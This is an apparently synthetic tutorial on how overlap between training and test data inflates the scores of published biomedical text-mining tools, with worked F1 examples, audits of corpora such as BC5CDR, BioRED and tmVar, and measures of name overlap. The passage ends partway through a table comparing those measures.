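# Evaluating a published tool on data it was trained on: how overlap inflates scores, and how to judge whether they generalise

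## What a test score measures and how training on the test data distorts it

Biomedical information extraction uses software to turn research papers into structured records showing which genes, diseases and drugs a paper mentions, and which of them it links to one another. Most researchers who need this download a published tool, which comes with an already trained model, and run it on their own texts without retraining. To choose a tool, or to decide whether to trust one, they look at its score on a corpus, a collection of texts that people have marked up by hand.

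Annotating biomedical text takes experts a lot of time, so the field has few good corpora and reuses them to both train and test tools. This makes it easy to accidentally test a published tool on texts it was trained on. The score then partly measures memorisation and overstates how well the tool will do on new texts. The size of the overstatement depends on exactly what data the tool was trained on and what the score counts.

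### One sentence, three tasks

*Chemical-induced disease relation extraction with various linguistic features* (Gu, Qian and Zhou, 2016) works through an abstract in which two "individuals with psoriasis developed a capillary leak syndrome following treatment with oral sirolimus".

Named entity recognition means finding names in text and classifying them by type, such as "psoriasis" and "capillary leak syndrome" as diseases and "sirolimus" as a chemical. The output is a start position, an end position and a type for each name.

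Normalisation (also called entity linking) attaches each name to an identifier in a reference database. Here the database is MeSH, the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index papers, and the identifiers are D011565 for psoriasis, D019559 for capillary leak syndrome and D020123 for sirolimus. The same abstract later uses the shorter name "capillary leak", which a good tool also links to D019559.

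Relation extraction means deciding which entities are related, and how. Suppose a sentence reports that sirolimus caused capillary leak syndrome in patients who already had psoriasis. There are two possible chemical-disease pairs, but only sirolimus with capillary leak syndrome is causal. A tool that pairs every drug with every disease in the same sentence will also return sirolimus with psoriasis, and it will make this kind of error often. Wei, Peng and colleagues, in *Overview of the BioCreative V Chemical Disease Relation (CDR) Task*, tested this method as a baseline for a public contest, and only about a quarter of the pairs it returned were correct.

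The right answers, called gold annotations, come from people. *BioCreative V CDR task corpus* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2016) describes BC5CDR, a corpus of 1,500 abstracts built for that contest and widely used in this literature. Two annotators independently marked the diseases and chemicals in each abstract, and a senior annotator settled their differences. Before that, the two agreed on 87% of disease annotations and 96% of chemical ones, so some gold annotations are open to dispute.

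### Precision, recall and F1

Scoring a tool means lining up its answers against the gold annotations and counting. An answer that matches a gold annotation is a true positive (TP). An answer that matches nothing is a false positive (FP), and a gold annotation that the tool missed is a false negative (FN). Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, give the standard formulas:

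- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose an abstract has 10 gold disease mentions, and a tool marks 8 stretches of text, 6 of them correctly. Then TP is 6, FP is 2 and FN is 4. Precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1 is 12/18 = 0.67.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two figures, which sits nearer to the lower one, so a tool can't get a good F1 from high precision or high recall alone. It does hide which of the two is low. In the disease task that Wei and colleagues ran, a plain dictionary look-up found 67% of the gold diseases, but 57% of its answers were wrong. One team's system was right in 91% of its answers and found only 36% of the diseases. Their F1 scores were 52.3 and 51.3, practically a tie, for two programs that nobody would use for the same job. (The best entry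 had 1,660 true positives, 192 false positives and 328 false negatives, for an F1 of 86.5.)

A score also depends on what counts as a match. Wei and colleagues compared the set of disease identifiers in each abstract with the set the tool returned, so a disease that an abstract names five times counts once. *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition* (Sänger, Garda and colleagues, 2024) counted every mention separately and required both the position and the identifier to be right, though the position could be off by one character at either end. The same tool can get quite different scores on the same texts under these two rules.

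### Why test data must be held out

People need an annotation tool for abstracts that have no gold annotations, so its test score is supposed to predict how well it will do on texts the model hasn't seen.

A program that stored every training abstract with its labels, and returned those labels whenever it was given the same text, would score a perfect 1.0 on its training data and find nothing in any other text. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (Elangovan, He and Verspoor, 2021) describes memorising "taken to the extreme" as this kind of look-up table. Real models are somewhere between the look-up table and a reader who has learned what disease names look like, and a score on training data can't show where a given model falls in that range.

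The makers of a corpus usually divide it into a training part to fit the model, a development part to tune it, and a test part to score it. BC5CDR, for example, has 500 abstracts in each part. The development part also counts as seen data, because developers use its labels to make choices about the tool. Sänger and colleagues therefore excluded any corpus whose training *or* development part had been used to build one of their tools.

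Testing a model on its training data is a well-known error in machine learning, but it still happens. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, call it a textbook error, and Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) name it as a common one in *REFORMS*, a reporting checklist for science that relies on machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan also collected reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together identified 294 papers affected by some kind of leakage, meaning that the model had information it shouldn't have had and scored too high as a result. The error is especially easy to make with published tools, because the person testing the tool usually didn't train it.

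Holding data out solves only part of the problem, though. Forman and Scholz explain that a test set is assumed to consist of independent draws from the same distribution that the claim is about. That distribution could be abstracts like those in the corpus, all of PubMed (the main index of biomedical papers), next year's papers, or hospital notes. The first item on the REFORMS checklist is to state the population the claim concerns, because a score is hard to interpret without it.

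### Four degrees of familiarity

Four situations cover most of what an evaluator will meet. They run from worst to mildest.

**The test documents and their labels were in the training data.** Here the score measures how closely the model fitted its training data, and it's close to worthless as evidence about new texts. An imperfect score of, say, 0.93 doesn't show that the test data was kept out of training, because a model can fail to learn some of its training examples. Elangovan and colleagues trained BERT, a general-purpose language model, to find gene names in a corpus called BC2GM, and recall was lower on the test sentences most similar to the training data than on moderately similar ones. They traced the drop to six sentences that the model hadn't learned, even though their text also appeared word for word in the training data.

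**The same documents were in the training data, with other labels.** A tool might have learned disease names from an abstract and then be tested on drug side effects in it. AIMed, a corpus of protein interactions, shows how much this kind of overlap can inflate scores. Each item in AIMed is a sentence with one pair of proteins marked, so a sentence that names three proteins yields several items. A random split spreads these across training and test data, and models are then tested on new pairs in sentences they were trained on. When Elangovan and colleagues kept all items from one document on the same side of the split, F1 fell by 13 to 14 points for each of three models. Labels for two protein pairs in one sentence are very closely related, so the inflation should be smaller where the old labels have less bearing on the new ones.

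Test labels can also leak when the documents themselves do not. For 1,400 of the 1,500 abstracts in BC5CDR, Li and colleagues took the relation labels largely from earlier work by the curators of the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD), a public database of chemicals and their effects. They put 100 freshly curated abstracts into the test part so that contestants would face some unseen data. A system might find the answers for the other 400 test abstracts by consulting CTD. Li, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Chemical-induced disease extraction via recurrent piecewise convolutional neural networks*, raised the F1 of a simple neural network on this test set from 52.9 to 68.6 by giving it features from four knowledge bases, including CTD. Some of that gain presumably comes from useful background knowledge, and some may come from test answers recorded in CTD, but the two scores don't show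 how much comes from each.

**The test documents are new but come from the same corpus.** This is called in-corpus evaluation, and it is standard practice for decent reasons. The corpus already includes a test part, everyone can use the same one, and its labels follow the same rules as the training labels, so a lost point usually reflects a real mistake rather than a difference in labelling rules. The score is a fair estimate of how well the tool would do on more abstracts of the same kind.

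Users rarely have more abstracts just like those in the corpus. Sänger and colleagues point out that people run these tools on texts with a different focus, genre or format, and that in-corpus scores most likely overestimate how well the tools perform on them. The test part of a corpus shares its topics, selection criteria and annotators' habits with the training part. In BC5CDR some of the resemblance is deliberate, because the organisers picked the 100 extra test abstracts to be about as similar to the training and development abstracts as those are to one another. This is sensible for a contest because it makes the test fair, but it also makes the test easier than most users' own texts would be.

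Names also recur between the training and test data. Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, checked the disease and chemical names in BC5CDR and the disease names in NCBI-disease, another popular corpus. They found that 62% to 65% of test mentions used a name that was already in the training data. Many distinct names are still new. According to the original description of BC5CDR, 718 of the 1,337 distinct disease names in the test part occur nowhere in the other two parts. But a few common names account for a large share of all mentions, so they largely determine a score that counts mentions. *Drug and Disease Interpretation Learning with Biomedical Entity Representation Transformer* (2021) reports results on a cleaned version of the test set because the official parts share many duplicate and overlapping mentions.

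**Cross-corpus evaluation tests a tool on a new corpus, but many of the names in it also appear in the training data.** Scores are usually much lower. Sänger and colleagues found three corpora that had not been used to train any of the five tools they compared, so they could score the tools on whole corpora and not just on the test parts. Such a score measures how well a tool handles a change of text, but it doesn't isolate how well the tool handles new *names*, since any two corpora about disease will both contain many mentions of cancer and hypertension. The score can also understate how well a tool generalises. If one set of guidelines treats "breast and ovarian cancer" as a single mention and another treats it as two, a tool will lose points for following the rules it was trained on.

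### A worked example of a mixed score

Evaluators often face a mix of these cases, because part of a corpus was used for training and part was not. Suppose a corpus has 1,500 abstracts with 10 gold mentions in each, and a tool was trained on 1,000 of the abstracts. Its recall is 0.97 on those and 0.80 on the other 500. An evaluator who doesn't know about this overlap scores the tool on the whole corpus.

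| Abstracts | Gold mentions | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seen in training | 10,000 | 9,700 | 0.97 |
| 500 unseen | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.80 |
| All 1,500 | 15,000 | 13,700 | 0.91 |

A user who reads a recall of 0.91 expects the tool to miss about 9% of mentions, but it will miss 20% in new abstracts from the same source. A rival tool that was not trained on the corpus, with a recall of 0.85 on both the corpus and new abstracts, would score lower in this comparison despite being the better choice for new text.

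In general, if *s* is the share of gold mentions that lie in seen documents, recall on the whole corpus is *s* × (recall on seen) + (1 − *s*) × (recall on unseen). The inflation is therefore *s* times the gap between the two recalls, here 0.67 × 0.17, or about 0.11. The share of mentions equals the share of abstracts only if mentions are spread evenly. They nearly are in BC5CDR, where the training and development parts hold two thirds of the abstracts and 65.6% of the disease mentions, so a tool trained on both parts, with the same two recalls, would still have a recall of 0.91 on the whole corpus.

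The same shortcut does not work for F1. Recall can be averaged this way because its denominator is the number of gold mentions, which the corpus fixes. The denominator of F1 also includes the tool's own answers, and a tool may give far more of them on one part than on another. Suppose the tool above makes 300 false positives on the seen abstracts and 4,000 on the unseen ones. Its F1 is 0.97 on the seen part and 0.62 on the unseen part. Weighting those by the number of abstracts gives 0.85, and a plain average gives 0.79. The pooled counts (13,700 true positives, 4,300 false positives, 1,300 false negatives) give 0.83, which is the actual F1 on the corpus. Some weights would make the average correct, but they depend on the number of answers in each part, so finding them requires the counts anyway.

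The discrepancy can be much larger when targets are rare. Forman and Scholz give the example of a text classifier tested on four portions of a dataset with 15 positive items in total. Averaging the four F1 scores gives 69%, computing F1 from the average precision and recall gives 73%, and computing it from the pooled counts gives 58%. Their experiments supported pooling, and they found the other methods biased.

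### What memory is good for

A tool that memorises can still be useful. Kim and Kang built a very crude memoriser, a program that lists every disease name in the training data and marks those names wherever they occur. On BC5CDR diseases it reached an F1 of 67.8, against 84.3 for BioBERT, a language model pretrained on biomedical papers. But on names from the training data, the program had higher recall than BioBERT, 96.7% to 93.3%. Such a program might serve someone well if they only want to count papers on well-known diseases. Elangovan and colleagues also concede that, with training data of enough volume and variety, it may not matter in practice whether a model memorises or generalises.

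A tool that remembers a name from its training data can use that name in every future text that contains it. Remembering a document and where its labels go helps only if the same document comes back, and that document already has gold annotations. Both kinds of memory raise the tool's score on its training data, and the score can't be used to tell them apart.

So the error is in what people claim from the score. In the worked example, it is true that the tool finds 91% of the mentions in this corpus, however it does so, but false that it will find 91% of the mentions in your abstracts. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's definition, dependence between training and test samples counts as leakage unless the claim is about data with the same dependence. A score that partly reflects memory can therefore support a claim about familiar diseases in familiar kinds of abstract, but not one about new diseases.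 In Kim and Kang's tests, BioBERT trained on BC5CDR found 86% of the disease mentions in the test data. When they ran it on 5,000 PubMed sentences containing the term "COVID-19", which was coined after the corpus was made, it found 3.4% of those mentions.

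## Finding out what a tool was trained on

The person testing a published tool usually has to work out from documents what data went into its model. The developers may have spread the information over a paper, its supplement, a code repository and the papers behind any older model they built on. The work goes in this order:

1. Read the paper, the supplement and the model card (the page that comes with a downloadable model), and list every corpus they name.
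2. Identify the exact version of the model you are going to run.
3. For each corpus, write down which splits the developers trained on and which labels they used.
4. Find out where the makers of each corpus got their texts.
5. Compare the identifiers of the training articles with those of the test articles.

Some of the tools below look clean after the first step and no longer do by the fourth.

### What the papers disclose

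In *AIONER*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2022) describe a tool that recognises six types of entity: genes, diseases, chemicals, species, cell lines and variants (changes in a DNA or protein sequence). They list ten training corpora: BioRED, GNormPlus, NLM-Gene, NCBI Disease, BC5CDR, NLM-Chem, Linnaeus, Species-800, tmVar3 and BioID. They trained on the merged training and development parts of these corpora and tested on the official test parts, so the development part of BC5CDR, for example, is not fresh data for AIONER.

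Luo and colleagues could not obtain official test sets for Linnaeus, Species-800 and BioID, so they set aside a random 20% of each corpus and trained on the rest. Anyone who scores AIONER's cell-line recognition on all of BioID is therefore using a test set that is about 80% training data. By the formula in the previous section, this inflates recall by about 80% of the gap between recall on seen and unseen text. Testing only on the held-out 20% would fix this, but nobody else can rebuild the random split without their list of articles, or the code and random seed that produced it.

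Differences in labelling can also lower a tool's score on BioID. About 30% of its cell-line annotations end in "cell" or "cells", and Luo and colleagues removed that ending before training. A tool trained on the shortened labels will mark "HeLa" where the public corpus has "HeLa cells", which an exact-match score counts as wrong. AIONER could do rather badly on the public version of BioID despite having trained on most of its text, so a low score isn't evidence that the test data was new to the tool either.

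The splits in a paper describe its experiments, but the model that people download may be a different one. After scoring a tool, developers have good reason to retrain it on all their data, since more data usually makes a better tool. Luo and colleagues released a trained AIONER model without saying in the paper's main text which splits they trained it on. Sarol, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating deep learning architectures for enhanced biomedical relation extraction*, borrowed nearly all of AIONER's list of corpora and state that they trained their final name recogniser on both the training and test parts of the corpora they added. If the documentation doesn't specify the splits, it is safest to ask the developers, and to treat the whole corpus as seen if they don't answer.

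### Which model, and which part of it

SciSpacy, a popular toolkit, isn't one model. Sänger and colleagues list four, each of which its developers trained on a different corpus:

- BC5CDR, for chemicals and diseases
- CRAFT, for genes, proteins, chemicals, species and cell types
- JNLPBA, for proteins, DNA, RNA, cell lines and cell types
- BioNLP13 CG, for diseases, chemicals, genes and species

One of these four SciSpacy models was trained on BC5CDR, and the other three were not. If a paper reports a BC5CDR score for "SciSpacy" without naming the model, the reader can't tell whether the result is in-corpus or cross-corpus.

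For bent, another tool in the same comparison, the model card is more useful than the paper. The tool's developers trained it on 15 corpora for chemicals, 9 for diseases, 19 for genes and 9 for species, but Sänger and colleagues name only two for each type and refer readers to the model pages for the rest.

A tool that recognises names and also links them to a database contains at least two models, which often have different training data. BERN2's developers, for example, trained its recogniser on NCBI Disease for diseases and a corpus called BC4CHEMD for chemicals, but they trained its linking component on BC5CDR. Someone who checked only the recogniser's training data would miss this overlap. A BC5CDR score for BERN2 is cross-corpus only if it measures recognition alone.

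Web services are harder still, because the operator can replace the model without the user noticing. PubTator, a service of the US National Library of Medicine, annotates all of PubMed and processes texts that users submit. Sänger and colleagues had no access to its source code and no record of its updates, so they pieced together what it was trained on from several publications. They also recorded the date they accessed it, 21 July 2023, which anyone testing a web service should do.

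(Names cause confusion too. GNormPlus and tmVar are each the name of a program *and* of a corpus. Wei, Allot and colleagues (2022), in *tmVar 3.0*, describe a program that finds variants and links them to databases. The corpus called tmVar3 or tmVar v3 is a set of 500 annotated abstracts.)

### How BioRED's test set became development data

The third step, writing down the splits, assumes that a corpus has one fixed set of them. BioRED has had two.

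Luo, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *BioRED*, annotated 600 abstracts with the same six entity types that AIONER recognises, plus the relations between them. They divided the abstracts into 400 for training, 100 for development and 100 for testing. The organisers of BioCreative VIII, a later round of the contest series that produced BC5CDR, then gave all 600 to the contestants and tested them on 400 new abstracts. Lai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing biomedical relation extraction with directionality*, set out where the old parts went:

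| Abstracts | Original release | BioCreative VIII |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | training | training |
| 100 | development | training |
| 100 | test | development |
| 400 new | not yet annotated | test |

Label counts can help identify the data when a paper is vague about its splits. Sarol and colleagues, who built their system for this contest, report a development set with 3,535 entity mentions, including 1,180 genes, 917 diseases and 241 variants. Luo and colleagues gave the same counts for the original test set.

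So "the BioRED test set" can mean 100 old abstracts or 400 new ones, and a tool's developers may have used one set to build it and not the other. Developers who used the original splits kept the old 100 out of training, but contest entrants could use them as they liked. Lai and colleagues used the score on those 100 abstracts to pick their settings and decide when to stop training. For their contest predictions, Sarol and colleagues trained the relation models on all 600 old abstracts, including the 100. Anyone who downloads such a model and scores it on the "test" file from the 2022 release is scoring it on its training data.

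Sarol and colleagues also show how far a development score can be from a test score. Given the correct entities, their relation extractor reached an F1 of 65.2 on the old 100 abstracts and 55.6 on the new 400, even though the version they ran on the new ones was trained on more data. Some of that drop must come from tuning the system on the old abstracts, but the new ones are probably also different, since the organisers added them to cover emerging topics.

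The 400 new abstracts were a well-protected test set at first, because in 2024 their labels weren't public and contestants had to submit predictions to a scoring site. Lai and colleagues have since added the direction of each relation to all 1,000 abstracts and released their dataset, so from 2025 on, evaluators also have to check whether a tool was trained on the new abstracts.

Their model, BioREDirect, was also trained starting from the weights of BioREx, an earlier relation extractor, rather than from a general language model, so it inherited whatever BioREx had learned. Lai, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *BioREx*, trained that model on BioRED and eight other datasets, including BC5CDR, which the 2025 paper uses as one of its two benchmarks. The BioREx paper reports using 1,500 BC5CDR abstracts, the entire corpus, and its main text doesn't make clear whether the released weights were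 trained on the test set. If they were, BioREDirect started from weights already trained on the test answers. Someone who read only the 2025 description of the splits would have no reason to suspect this.

### Corpora made from other corpora

Corpus makers often save work by adding a new layer of labels to texts that someone has already annotated. They give the result a new name, which hides its overlap with the earlier corpus.

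| Corpus | Where its texts come from |
|---|---|
| GNormPlus | BioCreative II GN (543 articles) and Citation GIA (151 articles) |
| BioRED | NCBI Disease, NLM-Gene, GNormPlus, BC5CDR and tmVar |
| DrugProt | ChemProt, which it extends |
| JNLPBA | GENIA, for its training abstracts |

*GNormPlus* reports that 281 of its 543 older articles came from the training part of BioCreative II GN and 262 from the test part. A tool trained on all of GNormPlus was therefore trained on the older benchmark's test texts, with newer labels. The training data for AIONER, HunFlair2 (Sänger and colleagues' own tool) and PubTator's gene recogniser includes GNormPlus. Similarly, ChemProt is not a clean test for BioREx, whose training data includes DrugProt.

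BioRED is the most complicated case because it reuses both articles and labels from earlier corpora. Luo and colleagues say they randomly sampled its articles from the five corpora in the table. For the entities, annotators corrected the earlier annotations and the output of PubTator. They annotated the relations from scratch, except for the chemical-disease relations already in BC5CDR. An abstract that appears in both BioRED and BC5CDR is therefore likely to have some of the same labels in each.

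The AIONER team dealt with this properly. They noticed that some documents were in both BioRED and other corpora on their list, and they removed any that were in a test set from the training data. This takes almost no effort. However, Luo and colleagues mention "a few documents", whereas the description of how BioRED was sampled suggests that nearly all of its 600 abstracts should also be in one of the other corpora. (The two papers share most of their authors.) Perhaps only a few were in the training part of one corpus and the test part of another. The filter also protects only the scores in the paper, and the downloadable model may still have been trained on those documents.

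Lai and colleagues trained BioREx on BioRED and BC5CDR together and tested it on the original BioRED test set. They mention no check for shared abstracts in the main text of their paper. Adding BC5CDR raised the F1 for chemical-disease relations from 76.5 to 79.3. Shared abstracts may account for part of that gain, but the gain alone doesn't prove it, since adding DrugProt, which isn't among BioRED's sources, raised the F1 for gene-chemical relations by more, from 78.3 to 85.8.

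### Comparing identifiers: BioRED and tmVar v3

Most biomedical abstracts have a PubMed identifier, a number that is the same in every corpus. The fifth step is to list the identifiers of the training articles and those of the test articles, count how many appear in both lists, and divide by the number of *test* articles. Full-text corpora such as Linnaeus may use identifiers from PubMed Central, the full-text archive, and these have to be converted to PubMed identifiers first.

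One published comparison needs this check. Sänger and colleagues trained HunFlair2 on BioRED and other corpora, then tested it and three rival tools on the gene annotations of tmVar v3. A fifth tool, SciSpacy, has no score there because it doesn't link genes to a database. The team chose tmVar v3 because, according to the documentation, none of the five tools had trained on it. That is true of the corpus under that name, but BioRED's creators took some of their abstracts from tmVar and labelled the genes in them. tmVar v3 has 500 abstracts, the same number as the original tmVar, and appears to be a re-annotation of the same texts. So HunFlair2 had probably trained on some of the abstracts it was tested on, with labels of the type being tested.

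The overlap follows from how BioRED was made, but its size is unclear because neither Luo and colleagues nor Sänger and colleagues give a count by identifier. Two rough clues suggest that it's more than a handful.

The first clue is that BioRED has many variant mentions, with 1,381 in 600 abstracts. That is 2.3 per abstract, compared with 3.8 in tmVar3. So many would be surprising if nearly all the abstracts came from corpora about chemicals, diseases and genes, although papers on hereditary disease do mention a lot of variants.

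The other clue is an unplanned comparison between two studies. The AIONER team and Sarol and colleagues each started with a recogniser trained only on BioRED, added almost the same set of other corpora, and scored the result on the same 100 abstracts, the old BioRED test set. The AIONER team removed shared documents, and their F1 for variants rose from 87.3 to 88.5. Sarol and colleagues mention no such filter and included the test part of tmVar3, and their F1 rose from 88.1 to 97.7. That works out at 235 of the 241 variants found, up from 210, with false positives down from 26 to 5.

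Shared abstracts seem the most likely source of a jump like that, but two other results are reasons for caution. Sarol and colleagues also gained nine points on cell lines, where the added corpus, BioID, is not one of BioRED's sources, although the test has only 50 cell-line mentions, so a few lucky answers could raise the score considerably. On diseases, the AIONER team, which used the filter, gained 4.6 points, compared with 3.1 for Sarol and colleagues. The comparison is a good reason to match the identifiers, but it is too weak to replace that check.

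Any overlap would inflate HunFlair2's gene score, but PubTator ranked first on genes anyway. The chemical and disease results wouldn't be affected, because they come from a different corpus, MedMentions. Removing the shared abstracts from tmVar v3 and scoring all the tools again on the rest would fix the problem.

### Clean status expires

Sänger and colleagues describe the PubTator Central version of PubTator. They could test it on tmVar v3 and BioID because its gene and species components had not been trained on either corpus, but the corpora were free of training overlap only for those entity types. *Text Mining Genotype-Phenotype Relationships from Biomedical Literature for Database Curation* describes PubTator's variant finder as a model trained on the tmVar corpus, and Sänger and colleagues report that PubTator's cell-line model was trained on BioID. Other components of PubTator had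 therefore already been trained on some of these texts, with different labels.

According to *PubTator 3.0* (2024), the new version of the service uses AIONER to recognise all six entity types, and Sarol and colleagues describe it the same way. AIONER's training data includes tmVar3 and BioID, two of the three corpora in the benchmark. The third, MedMentions, is not on AIONER's list, so it is the only one that would appear free of overlap if someone reran the comparison with PubTator 3.0.

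How much this overlap matters depends on the labels. AIONER learned variants from tmVar3 and cell lines from BioID, whereas the benchmark scores genes in tmVar3 and species in BioID. AIONER's training method also reduces the effect of the overlap. Each training sentence carries a tag for the entity type that its corpus covers, and the model learns to mark the remaining words as, for example, "not a variant" rather than "not an entity". The tmVar3 sentences by themselves therefore gave AIONER no information about which words are genes. However, AIONER was also trained on BioRED, and any tmVar abstracts in BioRED do come with gene labels.

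An audit therefore needs a date and a version number, and it has to be repeated when either changes. The linking components need their own entries. PubTator 3.0 uses a separate linking module for each entity type, and AIONER's list of corpora doesn't cover these modules.

### Two recent releases

*OpenMed NER* (Panahi, 2025) presents a family of recognisers that set new records on 10 of 12 corpora, and describes the evaluation as "exhaustive, cross-dataset benchmarking". Panahi first continued pretraining general and biomedical language models on about 350,000 unlabelled passages from PubMed, arXiv, hospital notes and a register of clinical trials. He then fine-tuned the models separately on each of the 12 corpora, chose the one with the best development score for each corpus, and tested it on the test part of the same corpus.

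So "cross-dataset" here means many corpora, and all the scores are in-corpus. The F1 of 91.2 for diseases on BC5CDR belongs to a model that learned from BC5CDR, and the 91.1 on NCBI Disease belongs to another model that learned from NCBI Disease. Neither number tells a user how the BC5CDR model would do on NCBI Disease, or on their own texts. (The unlabelled passages may include some of the test abstracts, without answers. That is a much weaker kind of exposure, and most current tools share it, since developers build them on language models pretrained on PubMed.)

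The audit also found a discrepancy in the split sizes. Panahi states that he used the canonical splits and kept the test parts out of training. But his table lists 15,935 chemical mentions for the training part of BC5CDR, which is the total for the whole corpus, plus 1,989 for development and 4,476 for testing. The training counts for diseases in BC5CDR and for JNLPBA are also whole-corpus totals. Most likely, these totals were entered in the training column by mistake, but the training files may have contained the test data. The scores can't show which happened, but counting the labels in the actual training files would.

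"Canonical" is also a doubtful description for two of the corpora. Luo and colleagues, who built AIONER, found no official test set for Linnaeus or Species-800 and made their own. For Species-800 they held out 20%, whereas Panahi's figures are 640, 80 and 80, which add up to its 800 abstracts. The two Species-800 scores therefore come from different test sets, and one team's test abstracts are probably in the other's training data.

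Yazdani, Stepanov and Teodoro (2026), in *GLiNER-BioMed*, took a different route and used no human-annotated biomedical corpus for the basic model. They collected about 115,000 passages from PubMed abstracts, clinical trial records, drug labels and patents, and had two language models label them. A large one, OpenBioLLM-70B, did the first 10,000, and a smaller one that had learned from those did the rest. They then added 19,000 examples of general text, mostly with machine-made labels. (What OpenBioLLM's own developers trained it on is a harder question, which comes up with all large language models.)

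Their main test is zero-shot, meaning that the model gets the names of the entity types in plain words and no examples from the test corpus. They ran it on eight corpora, among them BC5CDR, BioRED and NCBI Disease, and none of the eight is on their list of training data. This is testing on unseen corpora in the proper sense, and the overall F1 was 59.8. The same paper also reports results after fine-tuning on each corpus in turn, and those are in-corpus scores. On BC5CDR the main model has an F1 of 77.1 in the zero-shot test and 87.8 after fine-tuning. Anyone quoting a figure for GLiNER-BioMed has to say which it is. (The difference between the two doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning exactly, because the zero-shot test accepted any overlap with the correct words and the other required an exact match.)

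The PubMed abstracts in the training data were all indexed in 2024, which practically rules out any overlap with corpora finished years earlier, such as BC5CDR and NCBI Disease. But the training data may overlap with TAC, one of the eight test corpora, which consists of drug labels. The training passages include sections of labels from DailyMed, a US database of drug labels. Yazdani and colleagues had 31,778 of these sections after filtering. They sampled equally from five kinds of text, so roughly 23,000 of the sections went into training. They removed near-duplicates within each source, but they report no comparison with the test corpora in the main text.

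TAC is also where GLiNER-BioMed improved most on the best general-purpose model, by 17 points. That fits with shared text, but also with the model having learned how drug labels are written. The gain was still 10 points on BioRED, where the dates make shared abstracts very unlikely. If the training data does overlap with TAC, its annotations came from a language model and not from TAC's annotators, so GLiNER-BioMed can't have memorised the gold annotations that way. Matching the drug labels in TAC against those in the published training set would show how much of the text is shared.

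## Measuring how much of the test data the tool has already seen

Matching article identifiers shows which test articles were also in a tool's training data. But the same sentence, disease name or gene can appear in other articles, and a tool that learned it there may recall it in the test. An evaluator therefore has to compare the two datasets at several levels, from whole articles down to single concepts, and express the overlap as a number. That number depends heavily on the measure used. For NCBI-Disease, the overlap in disease names between the training and test parts is 9% by one common measure, even though about 41% of the distinct names in the test part also occur in the training part.

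### Articles, text, names and concepts

Matching identifiers is quick and finds the most serious overlap, but it works badly for corpora that don't consist of articles. According to *An analysis on the entity annotations in biological corpora*, BC2GM consists of separate sentences, and so does BioInfer, a corpus of protein interactions whose sentences come from more than 800 documents. Matching is impossible if the files don't record which article each sentence came from. It can also mislead for BioID, whose 13,697 "documents" are figure captions. A paper usually has several figures, so a test caption can be new even though another caption from the same paper was in the training data.

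The next check compares the text itself. Split both datasets into sentences, put them in lower case, strip the punctuation and look for exact matches. Then look for near matches, for example by dividing the number of words that two sentences share by the number of distinct words in the two together. "Two patients developed a rash after treatment with sirolimus" and the same sentence with "three" for "two" share 8 of 10 words, a similarity of 0.8. This finds an abstract that has two identifiers because it appeared twice, and it works on loose sentences. It also turns up stock phrases like "Further studies are needed", which are harmless. It misses paraphrases, and it doesn't show whether the labels match as well. (An evaluator can also sort the test sentences into bands by similarity and score each band separately.)

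Two datasets with no text in common can still share many names. In BioRED, Luo and colleagues found that 55.4% of the disease names in the original test set were absent from the training and development sets, so the other 44.6% had already appeared there. Comparing names catches most of what a tool could get right from a memorised list, but an exact comparison counts "tumor" and "tumour" as different names. It also misses synonyms, such as Motrin and ibuprofen, an example from Kim and Kang. Name matching can overstate the overlap too, because a familiar name can have a new meaning. "TPO" may stand for the thyroid peroxidase gene in one paper and the thrombopoietin gene in another.

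The training data can also contain single words from a test name, and this doesn't always help the tool. In the BC5CDR training data, every annotation containing "encephalopathy" begins with that word. Kim and Kang found that BioBERT, after training on these labels, marked only "encephalopathy" in a test sentence containing "acute encephalopathy", which counted as an error.

Concept identifiers solve the problem of synonyms, since Motrin and ibuprofen have the same one. But they exist only where annotators have added them, and JNLPBA has none. They are often unavailable for variants. When Wei and colleagues built tmVar 3.0, they found that more than half of variant mentions had no record in either of the two databases they used. Identifiers can also be too coarse. In dbSNP, one of those databases, a single identifier covers all the changes recorded at one position in the genome, so a change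 from T to A and a change from T to C would count as the same concept. The same word can also be linked to different identifiers for no good reason. BioID's annotators linked "mouse" to the house mouse, whereas the tool bent links it to the mouse genus. If two corpora differed in this way, a comparison of identifiers would list the mouse as a new species.

Kim and Kang used both names and concepts to divide the 960 disease mentions in the NCBI-Disease test set into three groups. Of these mentions, 599 (62%) have a name that is in the training data, 196 (20%) have a new name for a disease that is in the training data, and 165 (17%) have a new name for a new disease. Checking names alone would count 361 mentions as new, although more than half of those refer to a disease in the training data.

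(Kim and Kang's table seems to have its "validation" and "test" headings swapped. The official test part of NCBI-Disease has 960 mentions, and the table lists that total under validation. BC5CDR shows the same mismatch. With the headings corrected, 61% to 63% of test mentions in the two corpora have familiar names, slightly different from the 62% to 65% quoted earlier.)

### Three measures

Let A be the set of distinct items in the training data, and B the set of distinct items in the test data. The items can be words, names or concepts. A ∩ B is the set of items in both, A ∪ B is the set of items in either, and |A| is the number of items in A.

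- Jaccard overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
- redundancy = |A ∩ B| / |A|
- zero-shot ratio = (|B| − |A ∩ B|) / |B|

The zero-shot ratio, Jaccard overlap and redundancy all use the same count of shared items but divide it by different numbers. Suppose a tool's training data has 1,000 distinct disease names and the test data has 100, all of them also in the training data. The zero-shot ratio is correctly 0, since no test name is new, but the Jaccard overlap and the redundancy are both 100/1,000 = 0.10. If the developers then add a training corpus of 1,000 unrelated names, both figures drop to 0.05, even though the tool has still seen every test name.

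The shared items can't outnumber the test items, and the union can't be smaller than the training set. So when the test set B is smaller than the training set A, Jaccard overlap can't exceed |B| / |A|, and neither can redundancy. Published tools are often trained on several corpora and tested on a much smaller set, so this limit is often low.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How alike are the two datasets? | Jaccard overlap |
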